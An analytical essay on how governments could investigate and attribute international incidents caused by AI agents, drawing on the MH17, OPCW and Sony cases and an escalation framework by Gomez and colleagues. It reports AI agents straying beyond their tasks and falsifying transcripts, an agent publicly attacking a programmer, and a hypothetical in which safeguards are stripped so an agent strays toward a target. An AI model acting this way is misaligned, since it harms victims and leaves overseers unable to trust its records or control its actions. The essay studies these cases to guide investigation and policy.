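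The inquiry into Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) took much longer. A missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile in October 2015. A criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian military brigade in May 2018, and a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022. Russia rejected the findings, but Davis and colleagues say the published technical evidence persuaded most others.

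The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is backed by a treaty and has its own inspectors, but for years its investigators in Syria could say only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, not who. A joint body with the United Nations named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018, the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify culprits itself.

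| Event | Time to establish what happened | Time to establish who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the Cheonan, 2010 | 55 days | 55 days |
| Destruction of MH17, 2014 | Almost 15 months | Nearly four years to name the brigade; more than eight to convict individuals |
| Chemical attack on Douma, Syria, 2018 | Almost 11 months | More than four and a half years |

Governments did not always wait for inspectors before responding. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week after the Douma attack of 7 April 2018, but OPCW inspectors first reached the scene on 21 April. The inspectors eventually supported the accusation against Syria, although leaked documents showed that an engineer on the staff had disagreed with part of the analysis. The inquiry created a public record, but it could not have prevented a mistaken strike.

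Investigators of an AI accident could probably work faster, since they would not have to collect wreckage in a war zone. METR and Redwood spent only six days at OpenAI's offices studying how its agents had behaved. But OpenAI had invited them, and a company accused of an attack on a rival state might refuse to let investigators in.

Intent would still be hard to establish. The Dutch court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft. Investigators had known for years which brigade the launcher came from, but said in 2023 that they still lacked the evidence to identify the crew or show who had ordered the launch. A victim of an AI agent could similarly learn whose system it was long before learning whether anyone had ordered the intrusion.

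### Asking for help before assigning blame

Governments could cooperate on an incident before settling whether it was an accident or an attack. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs international help. They considered including intent but left it out, because officials can rarely establish it at the start and do not need it to decide whether to call for help. International health rules likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

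Officials would work through eight criteria. They first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident, and keep doubtful cases under review. They then check whether the incident is in scope and whether any of these conditions calls for immediate escalation:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody has copied the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained.
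- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

If none applies, officials consider whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether irreversible damage could affect other countries. The possible outcomes are an alert, escalation or no action, and even a near miss can justify an alert.

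Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents. Five led to escalation: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, large numbers of sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two linked cases of Russian disinformation. Two others led to alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, an agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, and nobody identified its operator or model.

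Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three cases. One was an alleged ricin plot in India in which AI had no confirmed role, another was OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the third concerned Israeli military targeting systems. The framework supposedly excludes no field, yet they dropped the targeting case because it was military. They suggest that a later version might refer such cases elsewhere. Without that change, the procedure could miss accidents in military networks, which are among the most likely to start a conflict.

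The tests also showed that the evidence is scattered. AI developers hold records of conversations, internal safety assessments and staff warnings, and are unlikely to share them unless the law requires it. In the Moltbook case, the platform's operator held the relevant data. The Russian campaign left little trace in any developer's systems, so intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors had to connect the incidents. Finding nothing suspicious in every AI company's logs would therefore not rule out a state campaign.

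Under the framework, officials who do not know how lasting the damage will be should assume the worst and revise the estimate later. This makes sense for requesting help, since an unnecessary request mostly wastes time. Assuming the worst about who caused the damage would lead to false accusations. The framework's results are tentative, because ten incidents cannot represent every kind of failure and other assessors might have classified them differently.

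### Records that could tell an accident from an order

An AI agent can leave the same traces in a victim's network whether someone ordered the intrusion or it happened by accident. The two cases differ in what people told the agent to do and how they reacted if it did something else.

| Record | What it could show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and settings | Whether anyone named the victim as a target or removed the agent's limits | The operator who set the task, and often the company hosting the model |
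| Transcripts of its actions and reasoning | When it left its task, and why | The operator and often the hosting company |
| The model's identity and version | Who made the model and whether outsiders could have run it | The hosting company |
| Account and payment records | Who was using the model | The AI company or a cloud provider |
| Staff messages, alerts and safety assessments | When people learned of the intrusion and what they did | The developer or operator |
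| Network logs | What the agent reached and copied | The victim and internet providers |

The instructions given to the agent are probably the most useful evidence. An agent that entered a health agency's portal while researching medical spending looks much less like a spy than one whose instructions named the portal. The model's identity is weaker evidence, because anyone can run a model whose weights are public.

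A suspicious government might think that the company had forged its logs. The company could make forgery harder by computing a hash of each day's logs and leaving it with an outside party. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the logs, so investigators could later recompute it and confirm that nobody had changed them since. They would still have to trust that the logs were complete and truthful when the company computed the hash. The agents might also have falsified the transcripts, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

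Investigators could also give the same model the same task in an isolated network and see whether it strayed again. If it strays in one run out of 200 on average, they would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it stray at least once (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). A repeat would show that the agent could have strayed without new orders, but it would not rule out that someone had been relying on it to stray.

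### Checks a government could impose on itself

A government can test its own conclusions without an international body. It could start by requiring analysts to state their confidence in each step of an accusation. Suppose they are 95% sure that an agent belonged to a company in a rival state. If it did, they think it 60% likely that somebody told the agent to attack, and if somebody did, 80% likely that the government ordered it. The probability that the government ordered the attack is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 46%, so a minister who heard only the 95% figure would be badly misled.

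A government could ask a second team to assess the incident before learning what the first team concluded. If each team mistakes an accident for an attack 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But if half of each team's errors come from a misleading clue that fools both, they will both be wrong about 11% of the time. The second team therefore needs different evidence, which an AI company's logs could provide.

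Meanwhile, officials can take reversible steps, such as isolating damaged systems, questioning the suspected government privately and consulting allies without committing to a culprit. Sanctions are harder to take back, but if they expire unless renewed, sanctions imposed by mistake would not continue through neglect.

A delay before using force can be worthwhile even when the evidence seems strong enough to act. Let *p* be the probability of guilt, *C* the harm of punishing an innocent state, *s* the chance that waiting reveals the truth, and *d* the cost of the delay. For a government that would otherwise retaliate at once, waiting changes the decision only if the suspect is innocent and the investigation shows it. The delay is therefore worthwhile on average if

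*s*(1 − *p*)*C* > *d*.

Suppose that *p* is 85%, *s* is 50%, and punishing an innocent state does four times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.15 × 4, or 0.3. Although *p* is above the 80% threshold for retaliation, the government should still wait unless the delay would do harm equal to more than 30% of the benefit of punishing a guilty state.

A fixed waiting period is easy to announce but might end before the important evidence arrives. Governments could instead agree not to use force until they have requested the AI agent's records and received either an answer or a refusal. The agreement would need a final deadline, so that a suspect could not postpone the decision forever, and an exception for stopping an attack still under way.

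### Secret sources

Intelligence agencies often cannot show their evidence without losing the source. If an agency has tapped a general's telephone and heard him order an attack, publishing the recording would end the tap. Charney and colleagues acknowledge that a government with proof may still have reasons not to act on it. A rule requiring outside review could leave a country unable to answer an attack it had correctly identified.

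Davis and colleagues reply that private investigators often manage without secret intelligence. The Sony case only partly supports them. In February 2016, 15 months after the attack, a group of security companies led by Novetta published evidence linking it to the Lazarus hackers, but did not say that the North Korean state was responsible. The companies left open who had given the orders, which a government would have to establish after an AI accident.

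The MH17 investigators did better with public evidence. The United States said in 2014 that it had observed the missile launch but never published its satellite images, and prosecutors relied on intercepted calls, photographs and videos. The investigation took years, and a government in a crisis would need a faster method. It could show its classified evidence to a second agency or a few trusted allies, as the United States did at NATO in 2001. The accused state would not regard those reviewers as independent, but they could still catch a mistake, which is the main purpose of checking before responding.

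The objection is weaker for an AI accident because the most useful records belong to a company, and the victim can request them without revealing its own sources. Secret intelligence would still matter, because a reliable recording of an order to attack should outweigh logs that look innocent.

### Delay and deterrence

Waiting may encourage attacks. An attacker that expects a long investigation might achieve its aim before anyone responds, or hope that public anger will fade and allies will lose interest. Baliga and colleagues' warning that demanding too much certainty invites ambiguous attacks applies here too.

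Late punishment can still deter attackers if they expect it. The United States took 25 days to blame North Korea for the Sony attack, and it named the Russian agency behind the SolarWinds hack about four months after the hack became public, so a few weeks of checking would often add no delay. A government could also announce its checking procedure in advance, which would make waiting look less like weakness.

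This reply is least convincing when a cyberattack prepares the way for an invasion, because the attacker might need only a few days. Even then, the defender doesn't need to know who cut off its electricity to fight troops crossing its border. Blockades and large military exercises are harder cases, because they may or may not lead to an invasion. A government facing one could move its forces to safer or more useful positions while it investigated, but its rival might mistake this for preparation to attack.

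### False claims of accident

If governments punish accidents less harshly than attacks, attackers have a reason to claim that they lost control of their AI. They could also run it through a private company and blame the company's engineers.

Governments have told such lies before. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, the US government said that a weather research plane had strayed off course after its pilot had oxygen trouble. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, waited until American officials had committed themselves to the story before revealing that the pilot was alive and had admitted to spying. The lie failed because the Soviets had evidence that the Americans did not expect them to have. A victim of an AI agent could likewise withhold some of its logs and check whether the other side's account matched them.

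Claims about intent are harder to test, even when it is known who caused the damage. In October 2023 a ship's anchor damaged a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, and within about two weeks Finnish police had named the ship, which sailed under a Hong Kong flag. China later described the damage as an accident in a storm, but some officials in the region were not convinced.

One way to discourage false claims of an accident is to attach obligations to them. A government that says an accident has happened could be expected to stop the agent, hand over the relevant records, let outsiders repeat the task and ensure that the victim is compensated. An honest government would have reasons to accept most of this, and the victim would gain something even if the claim were false. But the need to compensate the victim would do little to deter an attack that brings a large military advantage. An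 innocent government might also refuse to release records that contained military or commercial secrets, so refusal would not prove guilt. Requesting only the agent's instructions and transcripts would make an innocent government less likely to refuse.

A deliberately arranged accident would be the hardest to expose. A government could have a company remove an agent's safeguards, give it a harmless task that would bring it close to the target, and wait for it to stray. The instructions and transcripts would be genuine, and the agent might stray again when investigators repeated the task. Messages explaining why the company had removed the safeguards could reveal the plan, but Gomez and colleagues expect developers to withhold internal safety records, among other records. The missing safeguards alone would be weak evidence of a plan, since OpenAI had reduced safeguards for an ordinary test.

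Repeated accidents would be more suspicious. If a stray agent were equally likely to hit any of 20 countries, the chance that three unrelated accidents would all hit one particular rival is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Real accidents may be related, however, because agents with the same model and similar tasks could repeatedly hit the same kind of target. A victim could therefore accept a first claim of an accident if the records supported it, while warning that it would hold the other government responsible for failing to prevent another. Since an honest government might suffer a second accident before its company had fixed the fault, the victim should demand compensation and a shutdown before considering anything harsher.
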